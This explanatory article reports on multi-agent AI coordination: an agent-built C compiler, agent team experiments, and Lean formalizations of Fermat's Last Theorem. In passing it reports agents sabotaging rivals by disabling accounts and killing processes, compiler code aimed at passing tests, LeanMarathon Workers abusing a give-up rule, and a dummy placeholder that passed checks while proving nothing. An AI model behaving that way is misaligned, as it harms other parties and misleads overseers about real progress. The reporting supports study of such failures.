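The tests also had to suit the agents. To avoid filling the context, the tests printed only a few lines and wrote the details to a log file. Each error was logged with the word ERROR and the reason on the same line, so a text search for ERROR also found the reason. The agents could not tell time and would spend hours running tests, so a fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample on every run, so it could notice when its own change broke something, and different agents got different samples.

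Together, the samples are meant to cover every test, but sixteen agents are too few for that. Sixteen independent 10% samples include about 81% of the tests (1 − 0.9¹⁶), and sixteen 1% samples include only about 15%. A fault that only the unsampled tests could catch would go unnoticed until someone ran the full set. Late in the project, new features started to break old ones frequently. Carlini added automatic testing of every change and stricter rules for accepting code, but never fully solved the problem.

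### Sixteen agents, one bug

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, the work was easy to divide because each agent could take a different test. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent worked on compiling a different small open-source project, such as the database SQLite or the language Lua.

Then the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel. The kernel is a single program that either works or doesn't, so they had only one failing test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one. The lock files evidently didn't prevent this, perhaps because an agent that found the job taken had no other job to choose.

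Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, an established C compiler that can already build the kernel. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files compiled with the agents' compiler, and the test could narrow it down by recompiling some of those files with GCC.

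Take an invented kernel of twelve files, in which the new compiler gets files 3 and 10 wrong. If it compiles all twelve, the kernel crashes in file 3 before it reaches file 10, and every agent starts repairing file 3. With GCC compiling most of the files, three agents might see this:

| Agent | Files compiled by the new compiler | Does the kernel work? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 8, 11 | No |
| A | 1, 3 | No |
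| A | 3 | No, so file 3 is faulty |
| B | 2, 5, 10, 12 | No |
| B | 2, 5 | Yes |
| B | 10 | No, so file 10 is faulty |
| C | 4, 6, 7, 9 | Yes, so C tries another selection |

Agents A and B now have different bugs to fix. Halving the selection each time finds one faulty file among 500 in at most nine builds.

Some faults appear only when the new compiler compiles both of two particular files. Suppose the code for file 4 or file 8 might pass the other a number with stray bits, which the other fails to clear. GCC's code would avoid the fault on either side, so the kernel works if GCC compiles either file. No agent in the table would find this fault, because A had file 8 and C had file 4.

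Once A and B have fixed their bugs, every file works when the new compiler handles it alone, but the complete kernel still fails. Halving doesn't find the problem, because the kernel works when the new compiler handles only files 1 to 6 and also when it handles only files 7 to 12. Delta debugging, which Carlini used for these cases, returns small groups of files to GCC and keeps each change that leaves the kernel failing. Here it can return files 1 to 3, then 10 to 12, then 5, 6, 7 and 9. Only files 4 and 8 remain, and returning either one makes the kernel work.

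With this method, two agents working on different files may still fix the same bug, because one bug in a compiler can break hundreds of files. Carlini reports that the agents could work in parallel again but doesn't say how often they duplicated work before or after. The method also requires a trusted program that already does the whole job. A team writing something new would have to find another way to turn one large failure into several small ones.

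### Agents for upkeep

Parallel agents also duplicate existing code. A new session starts with an empty context and can't read 100,000 lines before it begins work, so it may write a function that another agent wrote days earlier. Tests don't catch the duplication because both versions work. Carlini therefore assigned one agent to find and merge duplicate code. Others worked on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of the code it produces, the documentation, and the overall design as an experienced Rust programmer would judge it.

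It is unknown how much duplicate code the first of these agents removed. Newer models still duplicate code, or do something similar. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide from November 2026, lists problems that developers may see with that model, including a coding agent that repeats existing code instead of merging it. The advice is headed "Say who owns the code", which suggests that an agent may copy a function because it has no clear permission to change the original. A lock file gives an agent permission to work on a task but doesn't specify which existing code it may change. The guide also covers sessions that start more subagents than the task needs. It gives no rates for either problem, so it can't show whether they have become rarer since February.

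### What the tests missed

Carlini lists several shortcomings. The compiler could not build every project, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn compiled code into a finished program, were still buggy. Linux on x86 processors also needs 16-bit startup code of at most 32 kilobytes. The compiler's version was more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that part.

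Anthropic's *CCC*, the public repository for the compiler, describes a later version that uses its own assembler and linker by default. That version passes all 237 regression tests of the database PostgreSQL and has built more than 150 other projects. But the only paragraph there written by a person advises against using the code and includes the warning "None of it has been validated for correctness".

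Outsiders quickly found faults in the compiler. The repository's own example, a program that prints a greeting, failed on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux because the compiler didn't look in the right folders for standard files. *CCC vs GCC* (harshanu.space, 2026) reports that the compiler handled all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error, but joining them into a kernel produced 40,784 errors. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carlini's demonstration, which used GCC's assembler instead of the agents' own.

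harshanu.space also compiled SQLite with both compilers and ran 42 database operations. The results were correct in both cases, but the run took 10.3 seconds with unoptimized GCC and 2 hours 6 minutes with the agents' compiler. One query accounts for 98% of that time. It looks for values in a table of 100,000 rows that don't occur in another table of 10,000 rows.

GCC's version of SQLite answered the query in 0.047 seconds, far too fast for a billion comparisons, so it must have used a shortcut. The blog attributes the slowdown to the new compiler's slow code adding up over a billion comparisons, but that can't be the main cause, because GCC's version made far fewer. The version built with the agents' compiler probably compared every pair of rows. If so, the compiler had changed how SQLite works without changing its answers, and a test that checks only the answers would not catch the change.

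Lattner sees the same weakness in the code itself. The compiler resembles the work of a strong undergraduate team, but several of its design choices seem aimed at passing tests, and Lattner expects it to do poorly on programs the tests don't cover.

Carlini doesn't compare the team of agents with a single agent working for longer, so it is also unclear how much the team contributed. The model clearly mattered, because Opus 4.5, the previous version, could write a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real project.

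### Larger teams without a test suite

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments with teams of up to 80 agents. In one, 45 agents with the same prompt searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. In the comparison group, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. Both groups ran on Claude Mythos Preview.

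The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But roughly half of the team's flaws were outside the core code that the independent agents had to search, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within that code. The team found only 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws despite using four times as many tokens. Assigning agents places to search is evidently still useful when they can talk to each other.

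A flaw in one file rarely depends on a flaw in another. To test agents on work whose parts depend more on each other, Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Agents submitted changes as pull requests, proposals to merge new code into the shared version. As teams grew, the share of pull requests they merged fell, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and they left most of them unmerged, often because the changes conflicted.

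Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler. The compiler team did better, possibly because it was smaller, had lock files, or had a large set of tests.

Newer models merged most of their changes, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by staying out of each other's files. Anthropic measured this as code sharing. If an agent wrote a share w of a file, others wrote 1 − w, and the agent's score is the average of 1 − w over its files, weighted by w:

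$$S = \frac{\sum w(1-w)}{\sum w}.$$

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores (0.09 + 0.09)/1 = 0.18. An agent that works only on its own files scores 0. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 combined a fairly high score with a high share of merged changes. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and speeds too fast or too slow for a person to play.

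The same experiments help explain why agents collide. When 30 agents started on an early version of the game at once, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) named "mvp-game-loop". In another team, where each agent was told to make something impressive, more than half chose either a compiler or a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light), although they could have used their messages to avoid this. Agents with the same model and nearly the same context tend to make the same choice, so a rule like "take the next most obvious problem" leads many of them to the same problem unless something records which agent took it first.

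Overwriting gets worse when agents have conflicting instructions. Anthropic instructed three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. Agents on every model tested soon sabotaged one another, for example by disabling accounts or running scripts that repeatedly shut down a competitor's program. Across 120 runs per model, agents on Claude Mythos 5 ended the conflict with a truce 98% of the time. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end.

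*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) examines a milder conflict, in which several people each send their own agent to share something such as a budget or a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse than when one agent served everyone. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped with the shared budget. For the food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning them did.

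## Many agents formalize Fermat's Last Theorem

The tests for the C compiler covered only the programs someone had thought to include, but in mathematics a program can check every step of an argument. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used such a program, Lean, to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which statements had proofs and which were still open.

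### What it means to check a proof in Lean

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The proof is 129 pages long and builds on many earlier results.

Such papers leave out steps that an expert can fill in, but a formal proof includes every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which takes so many steps that people leave the checking to a computer.

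Lean is a programming language for writing these proofs. Here is a very small one:

```
theorem double_is_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) := ⟨n, rfl⟩
```

The part before ":=" is the statement that n + n is even for every natural number n, and the part after it is the proof. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, defines a number as even if it equals r + r for some r. The proof uses n as r, and "rfl" means that the two sides are the same. Lean would reject the proof if it used n + 1 instead.

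A small part of Lean called the kernel does the final check. An author can write "sorry" where a proof should be, and Lean then accepts the statement with a warning. This lets agents divide up the work, because they can state a lemma (a theorem used as a step towards a larger one) and use it before anyone has proved it. A finished proof has no "sorry" anywhere and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

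### From failed attempts to a shared graph

Mathematicians expected the formalization to take years. A project at Imperial College London has funding for it from 2024 to 2029. Anthropic reports that Claude's first attempts had some early success, but the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab behind the platform that replaced the first setup, adds that the agents duplicated work. Neither account includes a count of the duplicates. About 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding automatically generated ones, came from these failed attempts.

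The platform is called Prove2Me, and the paper of the same name (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a simpler, more obvious method breaks down. In that method, a large proof is written out with "sorry" in every gap, and agents fill the gaps in a shared set of files. When one lemma changes, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it. Agents editing the same files also interfere with each other, as the compiler team's agents did when they overwrote each other's fixes. Agents may also formalize the same lemma in incompatible ways, so that neither version can be used with the other's results.

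Prove2Me keeps statements apart from proofs. The work goes like this:

1. An agent posts a theorem as a "card" with a Lean statement and a description in plain language. Nobody can change the statement afterwards.
2. To split a hard theorem, an agent writes a proof-sketch. This is a Lean proof with no gaps of its own, but it can rely on other cards, including ones that nobody has proved yet.
3. Each open card is now a separate task. An agent can prove it without compiling the theorem that needs it.
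4. The platform compiles each proof and checks that it proves exactly the statement on the card. Once all the cards in a sketch have proofs, the theorem above them counts as proved too.
5. Before posting a new card, an agent searches the descriptions for an existing one it can use.

The cards form a dependency graph that links each theorem to the statements its proof needs. Agents query the graph to find open cards and choose what to prove next, so they don't have to remember the state of the project, which would soon become too large for any context window.

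A card is more precise than the compiler team's lock files, because it contains an exact statement instead of a file name that an agent made up. Two agents can still state the same lemma in different ways, so Chen and colleagues recommend "milestones" for the most important lemmas, each with a single official Lean version. Several agents may also submit proofs of the same card, so the graph alone doesn't stop two of them from working on it at once.

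### A graph with three lemmas

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a theorem about cubes that Huang proved in 2019. If you choose more than half of the corners of an n-dimensional cube, at least one chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours. In a square, for example, any three corners include one that is next to both of the others.

An n-dimensional cube has 2ⁿ corners. The proof uses a matrix Aₙ with one row and one column for each corner. Its entries are 1 or −1 where two corners are neighbours and 0 elsewhere. A number λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix A if Av = λv for some non-zero vector v. The theorem follows from three lemmas:

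- **Spectrum:** half of the 2ⁿ eigenvalues of Aₙ are √n and the other half are −√n.
- **Interlacing:** if only m of a symmetric matrix's N rows and the matching columns remain, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at least the (1 + N − m)-th largest of the original.
- **Degree:** in any graph with a matrix of this kind, some corner has at least as many neighbours as the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

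Let H be a choice of 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners, A_H the part of Aₙ that belongs to them, and Δ(H) the largest number of chosen neighbours that any chosen corner has. The sketch combines the lemmas as follows:

$$\Delta(H) \;\ge\; \lambda_1(A_H) \;\ge\; \lambda_{1+2^n-(2^{n-1}+1)}(A_n) \;=\; \lambda_{2^{n-1}}(A_n) \;=\; \sqrt{n}.$$

The first step uses the degree lemma, the second uses interlacing, and the last uses the spectrum. Lean can check this argument while all three lemmas are open. (The real graph has a fourth, minor lemma that connects Aₙ to the cube.) The work might then proceed in this invented order:

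| Event | Spectrum | Interlacing | Degree | Main theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform accepts the sketch | open | open | open | open |
| Agent A proves interlacing | open | proved | open | open |
| Agent B proves the degree lemma | open | proved | proved | open |
| Agent C proves the spectrum lemma | proved | proved | proved | proved |

The last proof completes the main theorem without further work. If a later project needs interlacing, its agents can find the card and use it.

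In the real run, one agent's sketch relied on a statement that was false. Another agent submitted a disproof, which Prove2Me accepts in the same way as a proof. The first agent then added the missing boundary condition to the statement and posted the new version, which completed the branch.

### Reviewing statements before proving them

Lean gives exact feedback on proofs, but it can't show that a statement is false until someone proves its negation, so an agent could spend days looking for a proof that doesn't exist. In the Fermat run, other agents therefore usually reviewed a statement before any agent worked on it. According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, these reviews caught several false statements early.

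At 10:10 a.m. on the ninth day, an agent found that a statement was false as written. The agents corrected it, and by 12:54 they had proved the whole branch that depended on it.

Reviewers made mistakes too. On the last morning, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that it held in a certain case. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof that used the lemma.

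That evening, about ninety minutes before the end of the run, a reviewer learned that it had approved another false lemma. After another agent objected, the reviewer rechecked its argument and found that it had wrongly assumed two maps must be the same if r times one equals r times the other. This fails for r = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Leaving the hour alone and adding six hours are different maps, but doubling their results makes them agree. Starting from 2, for example, they give 2 and 8, which both double to 4 because 16 wraps around to 4. The reviewer decided to post a correction.

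The reviews were only a model's opinion, and the timeline doesn't show how often they were wrong, because Claude chose most of its excerpts, mainly from important moments. But a bad review could do less damage here than in the financial pipeline. A false lemma wasted time, but it couldn't get into the finished proof without being proved itself.

Agents also checked whether statements were useful and how hard they would be to prove. On the fifth day, one agent realized it could prove a result without a property it had been trying to establish first. On the fourth day, another found that a lemma estimated to take "days" depended on a theorem the project had estimated would take months.

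### Eleven days and 13 million lines

The run began on 7 August. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. They closed the last open card at 10 p.m. on the eleventh day, and within seconds the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved.

The final proof uses 29,511 of the roughly 30,300 theorems the agents proved, so fewer than 3% went unused. It has 13 million lines of Lean, or about 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. The agents produced about 6 billion output tokens, or roughly 460 per line including boilerplate, which is a third of the compiler team's figure. People wrote the one-line goal and occasionally suggested priorities, but they wrote none of the mathematics.

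The graph doesn't seem to have prevented duplication inside the proofs. The proof files contain about 533,000 helper lemmas that the graph did not track, in addition to the theorems on cards. In Claude's own assessment two weeks later, roughly two in five theorem statements in these files were word-for-word repeats of a statement in another file. About a fifth of all lines were copies, and one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. Exact repeats suggest that agents copied text instead of solving the same problem twice, so the duplication may have wasted more space than reasoning. The result is still awkward to maintain, and 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs when the team moved it to a newer version of Lean.

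It is hard to say how much of the success was due to Prove2Me. Anthropic's account has no controlled comparison with the earlier setup, and Tianyi Peng, who started the project, also leads the group that built the platform. In another project, six agents on Prove2Me formalized a textbook in 151,000 lines, using two consumer subscriptions. An earlier system outside the platform used 30,000 agents and an estimated $100,000 to write 130,000 lines for a different textbook, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the platform's effect from that of newer models.

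### Is it the right statement?

Lean checks that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement has the intended meaning. If the Lean version of Fermat's theorem accidentally required n to be greater than 2 and less than 3, it would be true because there is no such integer. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Bourigault and others in which only about 43% of proved statements matched their intended meaning.

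The final statement of Fermat's theorem is short enough for a person to check. Anthropic also used a program called comparator, which confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a separate reference file. The finished build derives Mathlib's version of the theorem from the agents' version.

Checking more technical statements takes more help. When someone starts a project on Prove2Me, an agent translates the main Lean statements back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original text. A person then compares the translation with the original. As in MARCH, hiding the original keeps the agent from repeating it.

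People review only the goal, its definitions and the milestones. The intermediate lemmas don't need this review, because Lean accepts the goal only if they prove it. But a lemma named after a famous theorem may be weaker than that theorem. The Fermat proof, for example, contains versions of Ribet's and Mazur's theorems that are just strong enough for this argument.

A written proof can also be wrong even when the formal proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid motion doesn't match the argument in the accompanying text. This matters to readers who want to learn from the text or rely on its method, even if the theorem is proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends several tests to run before relying on AI-written Lean code. OpenAI released 722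 papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code, and many had not yet been systematically tested in this way.

### Can the checker be wrong?

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits found a way to make Lean accept a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which it explains in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Lean can work out a value from its logical definition or by running compiled code. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position in a text, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The "proof" used both methods to conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows.

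The kernel was not at fault. A proof that relies on compiled code needs an extra axiom, which Lean lists when a user asks what the proof depends on. The build of the Fermat proof fails if the theorem depends on any axiom beyond the three standard ones, so this trick would not have worked there.

The kernel had a serious bug in July. A researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of numbers, and the kernel accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had skipped a check on an unusual kind of definition. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report.

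The false proof also passed nanoda, an independent version of the kernel, because the researcher's copy was a week old and had a different bug that its developers had since fixed. Checkers with a common origin can also share errors, as votes from one model can. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had carried over that part of the kernel's design.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that the main checker had accepted. De Moura still considers independent checking worthwhile, since fooling both checkers took two unrelated bugs. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would presumably have rejected the Collatz proof.

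For the Fermat proof, comparator ran every step through the kernel again, and nanoda accepted the whole proof. Users can now run four additional checkers with one command, as described in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). The developers have proved mathematically that one of these checkers, con-leche, is consistent, so programming mistakes in its own code cannot make it accept a false proof. Bugs in the compiler could still affect it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who supervised con-leche's development, reports not having seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

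### LeanMarathon: one file and four jobs

A team can also coordinate through a single file. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, describe a system from June 2026 that formalizes research papers this way. Its shared file, the blueprint, contains each lemma in Lean and in ordinary mathematical language. All the agents run on GPT-5.5, and they have four different jobs:

- The Blueprinter reads the paper and writes the statements, with "sorry" in place of every proof.
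- The Target-Reviewer checks whether the main theorems have the intended meaning. It can report problems but can't edit the file.
- Each Worker takes one lemma whose dependencies already have proofs. It looks for missing conditions and easy counterexamples before it tries to prove the lemma.
- The Refiner repairs statements that the others have reported.

An ordinary program tests every change before it enters the file. It rejects any lemma that no later lemma or theorem uses, which is a simple check for work that has drifted from the goal.

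Some errors were subtle. In one case, a bound on an infinite sum was true in Lean even if the sum didn't converge, because Lean gives such sums the value 0. A human reader would have assumed that the sum converged. An agent reported the problem, and the Refiner added the missing condition.

In three runs, LeanMarathon formalized seven main theorems from two papers, proving 258 lemmas and theorems in total. The runs cost $189, $257 and $624, or about $4 per lemma or theorem proved. Workers made 135 accepted changes without any of the merge conflicts that held back the game-building teams, because each worker could edit only the area around its own lemma.

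An earlier version of the system spent about twelve days on one of the papers and proved none of its four main theorems. Its Refiner had no access to the paper. When a lemma failed, the Refiner invented mathematical machinery that the paper didn't use, and each repair took the blueprint further from the source. The Workers could also give up on a lemma if they expected its proof to exceed a certain length, and they abused this rule. After Zhang and colleagues changed both the Refiner and the Workers, the new version finished in about three days. They consider both changes necessary, but because they made them together, the comparison can't show how much each one helped.

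LeanMarathon also failed on a proof that needed a lot of number theory missing from Mathlib. The Blueprinter represented a number field, one of the main objects in the proof, with a dummy record and made-up values. This passed every automatic check but proved nothing about actual number fields, and the run got stuck when later steps needed one.

### A thousand agents and a database

In November 2026, Anthropic had a much larger team of agents prove Fermat's Last Theorem again, without Prove2Me. Martin reports that one lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers. They kept their Lean files in a Git repository and used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. All of them ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2.

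| | August run | November rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Shared state | Prove2Me's graph | Git and a database |
| Human direction during the run | occasional priorities | none |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |

The rerun took about a ninth of the time, but probably at least as many agent-hours. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours is 28,700 agent-hours, while fifty agents over eleven days would be 13,200. The larger team also needed more machines. When agents shared a single machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. In the rerun, each agent had its own virtual machine.

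The drop in tokens and length is impressive, but the second team had a large head start. It received the final theorem and 59 milestones as Lean statements, the definitions they used, a one-sentence outline of the route and 47 lemmas the first team had proved. As with MAKER's puzzle, people had done much of the decomposition. The August agents had to work out most of the intermediate statements and correct the false ones. The second team also used a newer model.

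The rerun shows that a team can do without a specialized platform once it has a good set of milestones and some shared record of who is doing what, but it doesn't show that a database works better than Prove2Me. The second proof may be shorter partly because the rerun dropped the separate file for each card, since generated text that isolated those files from one another made up 31% of the first proof by size.

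Agents have since formalized an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days. The staff gave the agents an initial blueprint, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues. The original proof covers about 15,000 pages, and the Lean version has 43.1 million lines. The work uncovered 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the team had to prove by a different route.
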